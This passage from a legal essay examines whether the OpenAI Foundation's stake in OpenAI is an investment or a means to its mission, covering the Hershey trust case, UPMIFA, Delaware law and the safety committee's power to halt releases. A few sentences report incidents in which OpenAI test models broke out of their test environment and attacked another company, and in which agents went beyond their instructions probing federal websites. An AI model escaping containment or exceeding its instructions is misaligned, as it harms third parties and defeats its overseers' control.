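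The trial judge sided with Fisher and temporarily blocked the sale on September 4. A former Hershey chief executive persuaded him by testifying that a buyer would probably cut jobs and close plants. The judge also noted that the trust's income had always exceeded the school's costs, and concluded that the sale seemed unnecessary to meet any foreseeable need.

On September 17, the trustees voted ten to seven to reject every bid. The highest came from the chewing gum company Wrigley, which offered $12.5 billion, or about $89 a share. Hershey's shares had closed at $62.50 the day before news of the sale. On September 18, the appeals court upheld the order by four votes to one, but it considered only whether the trial judge had any apparently reasonable grounds for it. No court ever finally decided whether the trustees could sell. The trial court lifted the order in October and told the trustees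 to notify the attorney general of any future plan to sell control. In November, Fisher announced that ten of the seventeen trustees would step down.

Pennsylvania's legislature also changed the law that November. Trustees of a charitable trust must now consider the effect of an important local business on its community when they make investment decisions. If the attorney general challenges the sale of a controlling stake that the trust's founder gave it, the trustees must justify the sale by clear and convincing evidence.

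### What the sale was worth to the charity

Klick and Sitkoff used an event study to estimate what the failed sale cost. An event study compares a share's actual return on the day of some news with the return expected from the movement of the whole market. The difference, called the abnormal return, measures what investors thought the news was worth.

When news of the sale broke, Hershey's shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30, an abnormal return of 25.5 percent. When the trustees gave up, the shares fell from $73.81 to $65.00, an abnormal loss of nearly 12 percent. Because the study covers only one company, Klick and Sitkoff compared these movements with Hershey's returns on 600 randomly chosen days and with those of six competitors. Both movements were far outside the normal range. The shares fell 4 percent on the day of the court order, but in one of these tests that fall was not statistically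 significant.

Klick and Sitkoff calculated that blocking the sale cost all shareholders together about $2.7 billion and the trust alone about $850 million, or 15 percent of the trust's value in 2002. These figures are probably too high, because Klick and Sitkoff applied the 25.5 percent rise to the company's value after the share price jumped instead of its value before. Correcting this gives a loss of about $2.2 billion for all shareholders and $680 million for the trust.

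The share price may have risen because investors expected better management, or because they expected a buyer to pay too much. Klick and Sitkoff argue that the explanation doesn't matter, since either way the trust could have collected the money. That is true for the trust, but it is less clear that society as a whole lost $2.2 billion, because if a buyer had overpaid, its shareholders would have borne the cost.

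The school could have used another $680 million to admit more poor children. Klick and Sitkoff complain that the trust, worth $8.8 billion by 2005, served only 1,700. The failed sale also left the children dependent on how one company performed. The best argument that the charity lost little is that the school already had more income than it spent, so more money would have helped children only if the school used it.

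Benefiting the town was not the charity's purpose. The trust lost more than $50,000 for each resident of Hershey, and it is doubtful that the town benefited. Wrigley had promised to keep the local factories open, while the Hershey company itself announced layoffs in 2007. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* accepts that a trustee could reasonably have supported or opposed the sale, but says the attorney general and the courts handled it outrageously.

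The trustees had the better legal argument. If every charity had to serve the public at large, whatever its stated purpose, an attorney general could object to the clinic loan because the same $10 million would create more jobs in a factory. A board could never be sure which purpose to serve.

### Whether these cases can guide a Delaware court

The OpenAI Foundation is a corporation, not a trust, but that probably matters less than it seems. England supervises charities in either form under the same system. In the United States, the American Law Institute's 1959 Restatement says the rules for charitable trusts ordinarily apply to charitable corporations too, as Klick and Sitkoff note.

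None of these decisions binds a Delaware court, and the statutes differ. The English Trustee Act 2000 doesn't mention nonfinancial considerations, so Green had to derive his test from the general duty to further a charity's purposes. A Delaware judge could reach the same result more easily by citing UPMIFA's eighth factor.

The trustees of the Sainsbury charities also had the court's approval before they acted, which protects them if the policy turns out badly. Directors who act without such approval take a greater risk, even if a court would later judge them by the same test.

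The facts differ from OpenAI's more than the law does. The two charities chose among many companies and controlled none of them. The Charity Commission's barrister objected that they hadn't considered staying invested and pressing companies to change. Green thought the trustees could reasonably prefer to sell, and with so few votes they could hardly have forced a company to do anything. Neither English judge considered a charity that controls a company and might lower the value of its own shares by holding back a product, as the OpenAI Foundation could.

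The Hershey case involved control of a company, but that control did not serve the charity's purpose. The school needed money from the chocolate company, which it could have earned from other investments. The American Law Institute used a thinly disguised version of the case in a 2007 draft on nonprofit law, which Klick and Sitkoff quote. Under the draft, keeping control of "H Foods" for the benefit of the town is not one of the "H School's" charitable purposes, so the school's board may prudently sell the shares and diversify.

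The same reasoning favors a charity that does need control to achieve its purpose. If the OpenAI Foundation gives up money to keep control of OpenAI, or to use that control for safety, it gets something it exists to provide. This is an inference, because the Institute's example doesn't cover such a charity, but it follows fairly directly from the Institute's reason for letting the school sell.

Pennsylvania's law is otherwise a poor guide to Delaware's. Pennsylvania hasn't enacted UPMIFA, and apparently no other state requires trustees to consider the local economy as Pennsylvania's 2002 amendment does. Delaware's attorney general would have no such statute to cite if he or she wanted to stop a safety delay because OpenAI's employees might lose their jobs. But a temporary court order and a hostile public were enough to make the Hershey trustees give up control of the decision long before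 any court had finally ruled against them, even though many lawyers expected them to win on appeal.

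## Whether the OpenAI Foundation's stake is an investment or a means to its mission

The American Law Institute let its imaginary school sell "H Foods" because the school owned the company only to make money. The OpenAI Foundation's reason for owning its stake in OpenAI is less clear, because it expects the stake to pay for its grants and also uses its rights over the company to influence how the company develops AI. If the stake is an investment, UPMIFA requires the board to diversify or have a good reason not to. If it is a program-related asset, which a charity holds primarily for its charitable purpose, the Act lets the board keep everything in one company.

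### What the Foundation owns

At the end of 2025, the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares. The figures come from a tax filing that the New York Times reported on December 1, 2026, as quoted by Slashdot. The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and awarded about $41 million in grants that year, or roughly 2.5 cents for every $100 it owned at the end.

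Both figures have grown since. According to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same filing, the Foundation approved $1 billion in grant commitments over the most recent eight months of the following year and has paid out several hundred million dollars. Not For Private Gain (2026) put the stake at close to $200 billion in September.

The Foundation held 26 percent of the company when the restructuring closed in October 2025. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. OpenAI calls the Foundation's shares "conventional equity," meaning they gain or lose value in proportion to everyone else's.

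The $26.8 billion is apparently the value of a warrant, a right to receive more shares later. The warrant pays off if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Suppose the price was $100 at the restructuring and the warrant lets the Foundation buy shares at $1,000. If the shares trade at $900 when the warrant expires, the Foundation gets nothing. If they trade at $1,250, the right to buy one is worth $250, or a fifth of a share. The warrant's value today therefore depends heavily on the chance of enormous growth, and if the share price fell, the warrant would probably lose a larger percentage of its value than the shares would.

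The Foundation controls the company through separate Class N shares. While the Foundation holds these shares, its board alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell material assets or issue more Class N shares. The Foundation's board decides whether to give up these shares, but it must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to any material reduction in their rights.

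Other shareholders also have some power over the company's board. As Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains, shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation would choose the replacements.

The Foundation could sell every ordinary share and still appoint the company's board. Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, raise this as a risk for investors, who would be buying into a company controlled by a charity with no money at stake in it. It also matters to the Foundation's legal position, because the Foundation could sell its shares without giving up control of the board, at least as long as its Class N rights last. The charity in the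 earlier example, which owns the only maker of a cheap tropical medicine, would lose control of the price if it sold. OpenAI reportedly plans to list its shares on a stock exchange in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the Class N rights will survive.

### How a charity this rich avoids being a private foundation

Ellen Aprill, in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, agrees with the Times report that the Foundation is still a public charity after the restructuring. Section 4944, Notice 2015-62 and the federal rules on program-related investments therefore don't bind its directors, though a court could still use them as analogies.

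The Foundation keeps its public charity status by showing that enough of its support comes from the public, generally at least a third over five years. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 shows $7.7 million in gifts and $1.2 million in investment income since 2020. It counts all the gifts as public support, which makes the public share 86.75 percent.

A gift from one private donor counts as public support only up to 2 percent of total support, or about $177,000 here. Gifts from other publicly supported charities count in full. The Foundation received more than $5 million in 2023 alone and excluded none of it from public support, so the money presumably came from such charities or from many small donors.

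The test counts what a charity receives rather than what it owns, so the enormous value of the stake doesn't affect the result. It counts dividends but not gains from selling shares. On the 2024 figures, another $14.2 million in investment income would have brought public support down to a third. A dividend of about 0.01 percent of the value of the Foundation's shares would produce that much. The Foundation wouldn't necessarily lose its status if it fell below a third, because a charity can still qualify with as little as 10 percent if other facts show that it depends on the public. But it does have a tax reason to raise money by selling shares instead of collecting dividends.

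The 2025 figures may be less favorable. The Foundation awarded nearly three times as much in grants that year as it had on hand at the start of the year, so it presumably either brought in new money or promised money it didn't yet have. If a single private donor supplied the new money, nearly all of it would count toward the Foundation's total support but hardly any toward its public support.

If the Foundation became a private foundation, its directors would have to follow all the federal rules that now serve only as analogies. On assets of $167 billion, the 5 percent payout rule would require it to distribute about $8.4 billion a year, about two hundred times what it granted in 2025. Federal law excludes program-related investments from this calculation, so how the Foundation classified its stake would change the required payout by billions of dollars a year.

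The 20 percent limit on business holdings would be a greater threat to the Foundation's control of OpenAI. If the ordinary shares counted toward that limit, the Foundation would have to reduce its stake from 26 percent to 20 percent or less, which would mean selling shares worth at least about $32 billion at the end of 2025. The Class N shares would be a bigger problem, because they carry the sole right to appoint directors and the limit mainly concerns voting power.

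The Foundation could try to avoid the limit by arguing that the Class N shares are a program-related investment, and it would have a good chance of winning. Its argument would be much weaker for the ordinary shares, since it openly counts on them to pay for grants.

### Delaware's clause on "trusts and estates"

The Foundation is a Delaware nonprofit corporation, so Delaware's version of UPMIFA would seem to apply. The Act governs any "institution," which it defines as a "person," other than an individual, organized and operated exclusively for charitable purposes, and "person" expressly includes corporations.

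But Delaware added an unusual clause when it enacted UPMIFA in 2007. Under Section 4710, the Act applies "solely to trusts and estates" that fall within the meaning of "institution," "institutional fund" and "person," and doesn't affect any other trust or estate.

On a literal reading, the Act doesn't cover the Foundation, because a corporation is neither a trust nor an estate. The legislature seems to have chosen the word "solely" deliberately. Delaware replaced the model act's tenth section, on keeping the law uniform among the states, with section 4710. It also put the Act in the part of its code on estates and fiduciary relations, separate from its corporation law.

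On the other reading, "trusts and estates" is loose shorthand for everything the definitions cover. Section 4710 would then be meant to reassure trustees of private trusts, an important business in Delaware, that a law on charities had not changed their duties. The second half of the section supports this reading, since it protects every "other" trust or estate and doesn't mention corporations.

If the Act excluded corporations, the rest of it would make little sense. Its definitions would list corporations and government agencies for no reason. Another section lets an institution delegate investment decisions to its committees, officers or employees, which sounds like a rule for a corporation. NCCUSL says in its comments that the model act already excludes charitable trusts run by banks or individuals. If Delaware had also excluded corporations, its Act would apply to little more than trusts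 that have a charity as trustee.

The broader reading is therefore probably right, but a careful lawyer wouldn't depend on it completely. Under the literal reading, the Foundation's directors would still owe the general duties of care and loyalty. They would have no statutory duty to diversify, but they also couldn't rely on the eighth factor, which lets a board consider an asset's special value to the charity's purposes.

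Whether the Act applies might make little practical difference. NCCUSL's comments quote the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, under which the prudent investor rule applies to the funds of charitable corporations unless a statute or other provision sets a different rule. Courts treat trust cases as helpful but not binding in disputes about corporations. A Delaware judge could therefore ask the directors why they kept everything in one company even if the Act didn't apply.

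### California's claim to apply its own law

California also claims authority over the Foundation. The Foundation has its headquarters there and, according to the California Attorney General's memorandum, operates and holds charitable assets in the state. State law makes the attorney general responsible for supervising out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California.

A state may have the power to supervise a charity even if another state's law governs the directors' duties. Bracy and Aguilar describe the attorney general's approval as conditional on the Foundation's operating under California charitable trust law. But under the memorandum, the directors owe their fiduciary duties "in accordance with Delaware law." That fits the usual rule that directors' duties are governed by the law of the state where the corporation was formed.

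California's attorney general reserved all rights in the memorandum, including rights in disputes over other transactions, so the state could still argue that investing charitable assets held in California is a matter of public protection and not only of a corporation's internal affairs. It has a decent case, but the reference to Delaware law makes that case harder to win.

If Delaware's Act covers corporations, it makes little difference which state's Act applies, since both have the same eight factors and the same duty to diversify. The choice matters most if a court reads section 4710 literally, because Delaware's Act would then leave the country's largest charity with no statutory investment rules. California's attorney general would then have a good reason to insist on California's Act.

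### Reasons to call the stake an investment

OpenAI usually describes the equity as a source of money. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) wrote that being a large shareholder would give the nonprofit "expanded resources." This description is hard to reconcile with the claim that the Foundation holds its ordinary shares primarily for another purpose.

The Foundation also acquired the shares as an investor would. Its board had independent financial advisers for the restructuring, and California's attorney general agreed not to object partly because the terms were "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" for the nonprofit. This evidence shows that the parties cared about what the shares were worth, but it isn't conclusive, because a university might get a similar opinion before buying land for a dormitory.

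The Foundation also plans to spend the money. OpenAI has announced a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. The Foundation began 2025 with $14 million, so it can't pay for that without drawing on its stake by selling shares, borrowing against them or collecting dividends.

The Foundation's power to stop a model's release comes from its safety committee and from agreements with the company, not from its 26 percent of the ordinary shares. The warrant is even less likely to help with safety, since it pays only if the company grows very fast. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favor speed when the public would benefit from caution.

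### Reasons to call it a means to the mission

The best argument on the other side begins with the purpose stated in the Foundation's articles of incorporation, which concerns the technology that its company builds. Many charities, by contrast, own shares to pay for work unrelated to the company that issued them.

Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argues that building this technology is only one of the ways OpenAI has chosen to pursue its charitable purpose, and must remain subordinate to that purpose. The letter quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who said the true mission was for the technology to go well for the world, whoever built it. This supports the view that the company is a means to a charitable end. But it also suggests that the Foundation could pursue its mission without owning any of the company, so the purpose clause alone doesn't prove that every share is program-related.

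The Foundation moved its own work into a company and kept control, rather than investing spare cash in a promising technology company. OpenAI did its research as a charity until 2019, when the charity's expenses fell to $3.3 million from $51 million in 2018, according to tax filings reported by Fortune (2026).

Suppose a university moved its teaching hospital into a separate company and kept all the shares. Few people would say the hospital had become a financial investment, because the university would still be using it to train doctors. If the university later let investors buy three-quarters of the company and planned to spend its share of the value on scholarships, its remaining shares would look much more like an investment. The OpenAI Foundation's stake is closer to this second case.

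The Foundation still presents the company's work as its own. In its 2024 tax return, it lists a video model, the free release of an AI model called o1-mini and a research partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory among its accomplishments. Sam Altman signed the return in November 2025, weeks after the restructuring. But the return attributes these accomplishments to the Foundation's control of the company, and a charity can have control without owning a large share of the profits.

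### Splitting the stake in two

UPMIFA's definition of a program-related asset applies to each asset separately, so the Foundation needn't classify everything it owns the same way. The Class N shares could be program-related while the ordinary shares and the warrant belong to an institutional fund, which the Act's investment rules govern. Similarly, a university's campus is a program-related asset, while its endowment is an institutional fund.

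The split fits how the Foundation acquired the two kinds of shares. Before the restructuring, the nonprofit managed the company directly and also had a financial interest, which Not For Private Gain puts at about 2 percent of the equity plus all profits above the caps on investors' returns. The Class N shares preserve part of that control, and the ordinary shares and warrant replace the claim on profits. This is a simplification, because the parties negotiated everything together, but it describes the exchange better than calling the whole stake either an investment or a means to the mission.

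The Class N shares easily meet the definition. The memorandum describes them entirely in terms of control, and they give the Foundation little besides power over the company's board and stated mission. The ordinary shares fit the definition much less well, because they serve the mission mostly by earning money for grants. If that were enough, nearly everything a charity owned would be program-related.

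The ordinary shares also protect the Foundation's control to some extent. If the two-thirds vote to remove directors covers all the ordinary shares, and the Foundation votes its 26 percent against removal, then holders of about 90 percent of the other shares would have to vote for it. That figure would fall to about 77 percent if the Foundation sold half its stake, and to 67 percent if it sold everything.

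That benefit is real but limited. Even if the Foundation sold all its shares, other shareholders could remove only a third of the directors in a year, and the Foundation would appoint their replacements. It is hard to believe that the Foundation holds $140 billion in shares primarily to make directors harder to remove. The benefit is a good reason to count the eighth factor in favor of keeping some shares, but not to call all of them program-related.

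OpenAI announced earlier that control would be "paired with an equity stake", which suggests another objection. The Foundation may need a financial interest for investors to take it seriously, or its own money to oversee the company independently. These are sensible reasons to own some shares, but they don't explain why nearly all of the Foundation's wealth should depend on the company it is supposed to oversee.

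The split is therefore the most convincing answer. Its main weakness is that the Foundation's use of the Class N shares can change the value of the ordinary ones, because its program and its investments are in the same company. A university, by contrast, can build a dormitory without lowering the value of its endowment's shares.

### What happens to the duty to diversify

If a court treated the whole stake as an investment, the board would need special circumstances to justify not diversifying. It would also have to show that it had reviewed its holdings within a reasonable time after October 2025. Keeping the Class N shares might still be easy to justify, since their obvious purpose is control, which the Foundation would lose by selling them.

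The ordinary shares would be harder to defend. The Foundation could sell them and keep most of its control of OpenAI through the Class N shares, so the board would need a reason other than the usual one, that the Foundation needs them for control. It could point to the shares' votes on removing directors, the difficulty of selling shares in a company that isn't yet public, or the risk that a very large sale would lower the price. Each is a good reason to sell slowly or keep some shares, but probably not to keep all of them indefinitely.

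Suppose the Foundation diversified by selling half its $140 billion in shares and putting the $70 billion into a broad mix of other assets. If OpenAI then lost half its value while the other assets held steady, the Foundation would lose $35 billion instead of $70 billion. It would also have money for grants and safety research while the company was in trouble. A public listing would make such sales easier, which would weaken the board's best practical reason for waiting.

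If the whole stake were program-related, UPMIFA wouldn't require the board to sell any of it. The directors would still owe their general duties of care and loyalty, and they might decide that relying on one company was unwise. But nearly all the wealth of the country's largest charity would be outside the Act's investment rules. That would be surprising for an exclusion whose main example is university buildings, and it would be harder to accept as the Foundation spent more of the stake's value on health grants.

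Under the split, the board could keep the Class N shares as long as they helped it pursue its mission. It would have to diversify the ordinary shares unless it found special circumstances for keeping them, and it could give some weight to how they help protect control. The Foundation could then make its investments much less concentrated without weakening its oversight.

### What would settle the question

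The Foundation's records would be the best place to start. Its board unanimously approved the restructuring, and a resolution from that time explaining why it wanted each kind of share would be strong evidence of the stake's purpose. A resolution written after a large loss would look like relabeling and be much weaker evidence. The Foundation's governing documents could also permit an undiversified holding, though the board would still have to act with care.

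The Foundation's tax return has separate lines for investments in "other securities" and "program-related" investments. The Foundation entered zero on both for 2024, even though it already controlled OpenAI. The line it uses for the $140.2 billion in 2025 would show how it regarded the shares soon after receiving them. That choice wouldn't bind a court, however, because the legal test is why the charity holds the asset.

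The IRS could confirm in a ruling that the Foundation is a public charity, or decide how the federal rules would treat its shares if it were not. It couldn't settle what Delaware's Act means. An agreement with both attorneys general on how to classify the shares would be more useful in practice, because they are the officials most likely to bring a case, but it wouldn't bind a judge either.

Only a court could authoritatively settle how the stake is classified and what section 4710 means. The directors could ask a Delaware court for guidance before they face a costly decision, as the trustees of the two Sainsbury charities did in England. They may prefer not to, because a judge who agreed that the ordinary shares were an investment might then ask why the Foundation still owned so many of them.

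## Whether delaying a model for safety is an investment decision

Even if the OpenAI Foundation's ordinary shares are an investment, delaying a model may not be an investment decision. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee would be telling the company to hold back a product, not trading shares. If UPMIFA's investment rules govern that choice, the directors must defend it as prudent management of a fund. Otherwise they owe only the general duties of care and loyalty, as they would when running any other charitable program.

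### The argument that investment law is the wrong test

UPMIFA's standard of prudence applies to people "managing and investing an institutional fund." Most of its eight factors, such as inflation, taxes and an asset's role in the portfolio, help a board choose between investments but are little use in deciding whether a new model would help criminals break into hospital computers.

Suppose a university's endowment owns shares in a drug company, and the university's medical school discovers that the company's best-selling drug causes heart attacks. The researchers publish their findings, the share price collapses and the endowment loses $20 million. Few people would accuse the university of managing its investments badly. It would be perverse to make the medical school suppress a finding to protect money meant to pay for research. On this argument, a safety delay is much the same, because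 the committee is doing the Foundation's charitable work and the fall in the shares is a side effect.

But the Foundation would be using its power over a company it partly owns, whereas the medical school didn't use the university's shares to make its discovery.

### The reply that control is part of the asset

Shareholders can lose as much money by voting badly as by trading badly. Since 1988, the U.S. Labor Department has treated voting a pension fund's shares as part of managing them. UPMIFA can be read as treating a charity's votes the same way, since it covers "management and investment decisions about an individual asset," and management presumably includes more than buying and selling.

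If the health charity owned most of a medical-supply company and re-elected incompetent managers for years while its stake lost half its value, it would be odd if the board could escape the investment rules just because it had never traded a share.

This reply is persuasive about the votes attached to the Foundation's ordinary shares, but much weaker about the power to halt a release, which comes from a contract rather than those shares. The Foundation's right to replace the company's directors comes from its Class N shares, which it holds to control the company. Those shares are probably program-related assets, and if so, UPMIFA's investment rules don't govern how the Foundation votes them.

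The better view is that halting a release is a decision about the charity's program, while continuing to own the ordinary shares is a decision about its investments. A board that expects its own committee to delay models has an extra reason to own fewer of the shares, because the delays could lower their value.

The duty of care still requires the directors to understand how a delay would affect the Foundation's finances, particularly if it has promised grants that it can pay only by selling shares. If a court did apply UPMIFA, the directors wouldn't automatically lose, since the Act lets a board consider the charity's purposes, but they would have to show in more detail that they had weighed the financial loss.

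Testimony by the Foundation's own chair, Bret Taylor, has made it harder to argue that safety oversight is one of its charitable programs. According to the group Not For Private Gain, Taylor testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026 that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety." The group also found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the company. A judge would more readily accept the argument if the Foundation gave safety oversight a staff and a budget. This would cost the Foundation little, because the company has agreed to provide, without charge, the people and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission.

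### What the restructuring agreements require

Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General signed in October 2025, the company's certificate of incorporation must require its directors to consider "only the Mission" on safety and security issues, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest." Delaware's statement of no objection contains the same condition.

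Because the Foundation is itself a stockholder, the rule, read literally, forbids the company's directors to consider the value of the Foundation's shares as well as Microsoft's. The two attorneys general probably did not think of a safety delay mainly as a way of managing the charity's money, since they excluded that money from the decision.

This is good evidence but not conclusive, because the rule applies to the company's directors. A separate paragraph requires the Foundation's directors to further the mission and to act with loyalty and care under Delaware law. An agreement with an attorney general can't repeal a statute, so if UPMIFA applies to a halt, the Foundation's directors still have to comply with it.

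The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, not the company. Under the California memorandum, the two organizations must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems," even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. For example, the company might have a policy of releasing any model that scores below a certain level on a test of hacking ability. If the committee distrusts the test, it can still stop the release of a model that passes.

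The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but may only observe meetings of the company's board. Within a year, the Foundation must have at least one other director who does not sit on the company's board, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The Foundation must notify California's attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority.

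### The meaning of "safety and security"

Neither phrase has a public definition, but the California memorandum treats all actions and decisions that the committee's members take in that role as safety and security issues. This is somewhat circular, because the committee's approval right covers only actions relating to safety and security. It should still help the committee in a dispute, because once the company's directors accepted that the committee had acted within its role, they couldn't easily weigh its decision against profit.

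The details are in two documents that OpenAI hasn't published: the contract between the Foundation and the company, and a resolution of September 15, 2024, in which the nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish both. The memorandum also requires the approval right to be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, but outsiders don't know what that practice was.

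A six-month delay to find out whether a model would help people make biological weapons is plainly a safety decision. A delay because the model would put millions of clerks out of work is harder to classify. It could serve the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, but many people wouldn't call unemployment a safety issue. In its November 2025 statement, Not For Private Gain regretted that the mission-only rule doesn't expressly cover other decisions in which profit and mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

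It is also unclear whether the committee can stop the company from training a model. It probably can, because the approval right covers actions relating to safety, and starting a dangerous training run is surely one. But although the memorandum gives the committee oversight of "model development and deployment," the strongest measure it names is halting a release. On a narrow reading, the committee might have to wait until a model is finished. This matters because a model can do harm before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was still testing had broken out of their test environment and attacked another company.

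The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from the company's corporate charter, goes further than delay. If a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, the company commits to stop competing with that project and help it instead. The attorneys general required the company to adopt the OpenAI Charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. However, Not For Private Gain notes that the promise would be legally binding only if it were in the corporate charter, which it is not.

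The corporate charter contains the mission-only rule, with one addition. According to the article quoted in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter 2026), the company's directors "must solely consider the Mission" on safety and security issues, "having considered the appropriate balance" of the interests that Delaware law normally requires them to weigh. The second phrase doesn't appear in the California memorandum. An investor could argue that it requires the directors to weigh profit before they turn to the mission. That reading would defeat the rule, because the same sentence forbids the directors to consider stockholders' financial interests. The phrase more likely records that the company struck the balance in advance, when it adopted the charter.

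### How the committee and the company have used their powers

Kolter testified in the same trial that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, according to Not For Private Gain. At other times it asked for more information before its final review, which also held up a model. He said nobody had pushed back.

This testimony is the best evidence that the committee has real power. It reveals little else, because the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether anyone expected the delays to cost money. A company that waits two weeks for more test results may lose almost nothing. The lack of resistance could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee hasn't yet asked for anything expensive.

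The company itself initiated OpenAI's larger interruptions in 2026. After the July incident, it paused some of its most advanced training in August and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The company said its Astra models might have reached a "critical" level of ability to carry out cyberattacks, so it required stricter security for work on them and paused the work that didn't yet meet the new standard. It restarted its largest training run on August 28.

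The next month, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar." This is closer to the decision the Foundation's directors might face than either training pause was, because the company had a new model and held it back for safety.

In late September, OpenAI also paused training of its latest models. It announced the pause hours after disclosing that some of its AI agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The company said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

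Public accounts attribute both pauses and the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra to the company. After the July incident, OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation, but Not For Private Gain couldn't tell whether the committee had known about the security failures that led to the incident. The pauses therefore show that OpenAI's managers will sometimes stop work for safety, but not what would happen if the managers wanted to release a model and the committee refused.

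They also don't prove that anyone knowingly gave up value. A company whose models have just attacked another business has commercial reasons to stop and fix the problem, including lawsuits, regulators and nervous customers. A company with no charitable mission might have done the same.

In November 2023, when the nonprofit controlled the business more directly, its directors risked a very large loss by dismissing the chief executive, Sam Altman. Fried and Reiter believe safety concerns were at least part of the reason. About 700 of the company's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, and within days the board reinstated Altman and most of its members agreed to resign. The directors had no legal duty to protect investors under the structure then, but the dismissal failed because the staff wouldn't accept it. A committee that halted an important model today could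 face the same problem.

### What the company's directors owe other investors

The company's directors and the Foundation's are mostly the same people, but the two roles carry different duties. Delaware law requires the board of a public benefit corporation to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated public benefit.

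The statute sets no weights for the interests directors must balance. Fried and Reiter point out that directors could count profit as a fifth of the decision and the other two interests as two-fifths each. A balancing decision satisfies the directors' duties to stockholders if it is informed and disinterested and at least some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Directors who fail that test still don't owe damages unless they had a conflict of interest, because the company's charter adopts a protection the statute allows.

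On this standard alone, the directors could probably approve a six-month delay that they expected to cost investors a great deal, but they would also be free to release the model. Not For Private Gain objected to the ordinary rule for this reason in a May 2025 letter about OpenAI's plans, warning that directors wouldn't have to put the mission first unless the company's certificate changed their duties. The attorneys general secured that change for safety and security issues. On other matters the ordinary rule still applies, and directors are left to balance the mission against shareholders' interests, as The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* observes.

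Under the charter, directors who follow the mission-only rule satisfy their fiduciary duties, and neither they nor the officers are liable for complying or for "facilitating compliance." Fried and Reiter expect this protection to apply widely because so many AI projects raise safety questions.

An investor might still challenge the rule itself. A corporate charter ordinarily can't override a mandatory statute, and the statute requires directors to balance three interests, while the charter requires them to ignore two. The phrase "having considered the appropriate balance" seems meant to answer this objection, and the answer is reasonable, though apparently no court has considered it. Even if a judge rejected the rule, the directors could rely on the statute's lenient test for balancing decisions.

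That fallback protects only disinterested directors, and an investor could argue that people who also sit on the Foundation's board aren't disinterested when the Foundation wants a delay and the other shareholders don't. Whether an issue counts as "safety and security" therefore matters most to those directors, because the charter's protection for safety decisions, in the language Fried and Reiter quote, doesn't require directors to be disinterested.

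### What the Foundation owes as controlling shareholder

The charter provision that protects directors and officers does not mention the Foundation. A shareholder that controls a Delaware company can owe duties to the other shareholders, and Fried and Reiter note that these duties can apply when it uses a right to block the board's actions.

The leading recent case is *In re Sears Hometown and Outlet Stores* (2024), from Delaware's Court of Chancery. A committee of independent directors wanted to liquidate one of the company's two businesses. The controlling shareholder, Edward Lampert, thought this would destroy value, so he used his votes to rewrite the bylaws and remove two of the directors. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that a controlling shareholder may generally vote in its own interest and needn't vote for a change it dislikes. But if it uses its votes to change the status quo,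 it may not knowingly or through gross negligence harm the company or the minority shareholders.

Because Lampert had interfered with the board, he also had to show he acted in good faith, for a legitimate reason and by reasonable means. He succeeded because he sincerely believed the plan would lose money and had grounds for that belief. He lost a separate claim about the price at which he later bought out the other shareholders.

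The Foundation's position could look worse than Lampert's because he intervened to protect the company's value. The Foundation might halt a release knowing that the shares would fall, and an investor would call that knowing harm.

The Foundation's best answer is that investors hold shares in a company whose charter puts the mission ahead of their financial interests on safety issues. A halt that the committee orders in good faith therefore serves the company's interests as the charter defines them. Fried and Reiter reach the same conclusion, although they think the arrangement is dangerous for investors. The Foundation would also bear about 26 cents of every dollar that shareholders lost, whereas the usual complaint against a controlling shareholder is that it enriched itself at the minority's expense.

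The rule in *Sears Hometown* may not apply in the same way if the committee halts a release. That case concerned votes, while the committee would be using a contractual right, and since 2024 a Delaware statute has expressly allowed companies to give shareholders approval rights by contract. If the company's directors refused to halt the release and the Foundation used its Class N shares to replace them, the case would be directly relevant, and the Foundation would need evidence that the directors were ignoring a real danger.

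In March 2025, Delaware's legislature ended controlling shareholders' liability for damages for breaches of the duty of care. This leaves the *Sears Hometown* rule on gross negligence with little effect. The Foundation still counts as a controlling shareholder because it elects the board, though it owns only about a quarter of the ordinary shares. Investors can still seek damages for disloyalty or bad faith, and can ask a court to block an action.

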